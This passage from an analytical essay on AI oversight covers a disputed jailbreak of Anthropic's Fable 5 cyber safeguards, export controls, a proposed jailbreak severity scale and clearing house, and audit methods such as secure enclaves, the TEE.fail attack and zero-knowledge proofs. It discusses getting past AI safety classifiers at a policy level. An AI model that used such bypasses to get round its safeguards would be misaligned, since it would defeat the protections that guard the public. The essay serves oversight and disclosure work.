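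Anthropic asked Moussouris to assess the Amazon paper. According to her account, as summarised in The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s frontier cybersecurity AI models*, the researchers gave the model open-source code with known or deliberately planted flaws and asked it to repair them, then assembled its output by hand into scripts for testing the repairs. She wrote, "That is not a guardrail bypass," on the grounds that defenders do this work every day.

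Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) takes the opposite view, that users bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days of release. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a bypass. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through. It calls these probably harmless requests a safety margin, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who gets one of them answered has defeated the classifier, but may have gained nothing dangerous.

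The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

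Most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product available again. Moussouris worked at Anthropic's request, but the Commerce Department's researchers did not. More than 100 security professionals signed an open letter warning that the controls could do more harm than good by taking a useful tool away from defenders.

The Record describes the order as the first known use of export controls to withdraw AI software from the public. The order gave the government a more drastic power than the AI Office's right to evaluate a model, but there is no published test for when to use it. Anthropic says it supports a government power to block unsafe models, as long as the process is statutory, transparent and based on technical facts. It argued that recalling models over findings this narrow would stop every leading developer from releasing new ones.

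As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to warn them promptly about significant jailbreaks. Anthropic also observes customers more closely, keeping data from Fable's users for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. Honest researchers therefore have to trust it with a record of their tests.

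### A scale for jailbreaks, and a shared place to report them

After the suspension, Anthropic opened its programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Researchers may publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same terms for biological and chemical jailbreaks. They think Anthropic was more open about cyber risks because of government pressure, not because those risks are worse.

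Anthropic also drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for
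- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

If the capability gain is zero, the finding is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else did would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Assessors can raise the calculated level but can't lower it.

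Anthropic says other public models could do everything Fable 5 did in the Amazon finding. If so, the capability gain would be zero and the finding would rate CJS-0, the lowest level on the scale. A government that accepted this scale would have had little reason to suspend the model, but it would also want to check the comparison with other models itself.

A technique gets a discoverability score of zero if it is hard to find and a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the full score if it is public. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but it means that a confidentiality agreement can lower the severity rating of the finding it covers.

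Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but want someone other than the developers to apply it. They propose a clearing house that would accept reports all year, grade them, and notify every affected company and the relevant governments at once. After a limited period for repairs, researchers could publish and receive credit, and the clearing house would publish how quickly each company fixed its models. Conventional software has had a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. It coordinates repairs among affected companies, and no company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

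In July 2026, a team from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released an open-source tool called FLARE-AI, which sends reports of AI vulnerabilities directly into the CERT Coordination Center's process. Researchers who use it don't need a personal contact at each company or a place in its bug bounty program. But the project is at an early stage, and it can't make developers respond.

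### Running the tests beside the model

Some disputes over access would be easier to settle if an auditor could get an answer without taking anything valuable. One way is to run the auditor's tests on machines the company controls and release only the results. Tlaie and Farrell call this "de facto white-box" access, because the auditor can run any process on the model but can't copy its parameters. In March 2025 they thought on-site evaluation was the best format but not yet feasible. By November 2026 OpenAI's pilot included a secure on-site environment.

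On its own machines, however, the company can see the auditor's questions and prepare for them. A secure enclave is meant to prevent this. It is a protected area of a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The company supplies its model and the auditor supplies the test questions, both encrypted. The processor then issues a signed statement identifying the program it is running. Once both sides have checked it, they release their decryption keys, and the program returns only the results they agreed to share.

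Enclaves slow computing only slightly. In a 2024 study of Nvidia's H100 chips, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that using an enclave slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%. The slowdown nearly disappeared for the largest model they tested, which had 70 billion parameters.

In October 2025 researchers showed that an attack called TEE.fail can extract secret keys from these protected processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which employees of the company under test usually have in an AI audit. A dishonest company could use the keys to read the auditor's questions or forge the signed statement. Running the audit in a neutral data centre would reduce this risk, but the company would then have to trust someone else with its model.

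Even if the enclave works perfectly, the results also reveal some information. If the agreed result is the gap between two groups' approval rates, rounded to a whole percentage point, it has 201 possible values and reveals at most log₂(201) ≈ 7.7 bits, whereas the 1,540 approvals and refusals behind it could reveal up to 1,540 bits. But an auditor who can define the groups freely could put a single applicant in each group and recover individual decisions. About twenty well-chosen decisions are enough to find the lender's boundary, so the lender has to limit the questions as well as the form of the answers.

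A large model is much safer in this respect. The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up 112 billion bits. Even 10,000 results of this kind would contain less than a millionth as much information.

### Proving a result without showing the model

Cryptographic proofs don't depend on special hardware. The company first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights. Nobody can work out the weights from it, and the company can't feasibly find different weights that match it. The company then runs the model and attaches a zero-knowledge proof to the result. Anyone can check the proof to confirm that the committed model produced that result, without learning anything else about the weights.

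If the company provides proofs with customers' answers too, it can't pass an audit with one model and serve customers another. It also can't treat the auditor's applications differently from customers', unless the committed model itself does so.

The difficulty is that making the proofs takes a lot of computing time. *zkLLM*, a 2024 paper by Haochen Sun and colleagues, handled language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Proving one pass of the model over a text took up to 15 minutes, and each proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. If a lender used such a model and needed one pass per application, proving all 1,540 decisions in the earlier audit would take up to 16 days on one processor. At that speed, a service that answers 100 million questions a day would need about a million processors running constantly to prove one pass per question.

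Spot checks take much less computing than proving every answer. In *OATH*, a 2024 system for proving fairness, the company commits to its answers and then proves only a sample of them. If 1% of customers got an answer that didn't come from the committed model, a random check of 300 answers would catch at least one of these about 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. At 15 minutes per proof, the check would take 75 hours of computing, no matter how many customers the service has. *OATH* handled networks with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than a modern language model has.

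Another system from the same year, *ZkAudit*, can also prove that a company trained the committed model on a particular committed dataset. A copyright holder could then check whether the dataset contains their work without seeing the rest of it. The researchers demonstrated the system on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. *ZkAudit* keeps the weights and data secret but reveals the model's architecture.

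A valid proof can still mislead if the company chooses the test cases. A lender could prove that its approval gap is only 2 points among applicants it had picked to produce that result. The auditor therefore has to choose the applicants, or at least check how the lender chose them.

Proofs of this kind are also poorly suited to testing for jailbreaks, because they cover only a given list of prompts. An auditor in a secure environment can at least search for new jailbreak prompts, and can use the model's gradients to do so.
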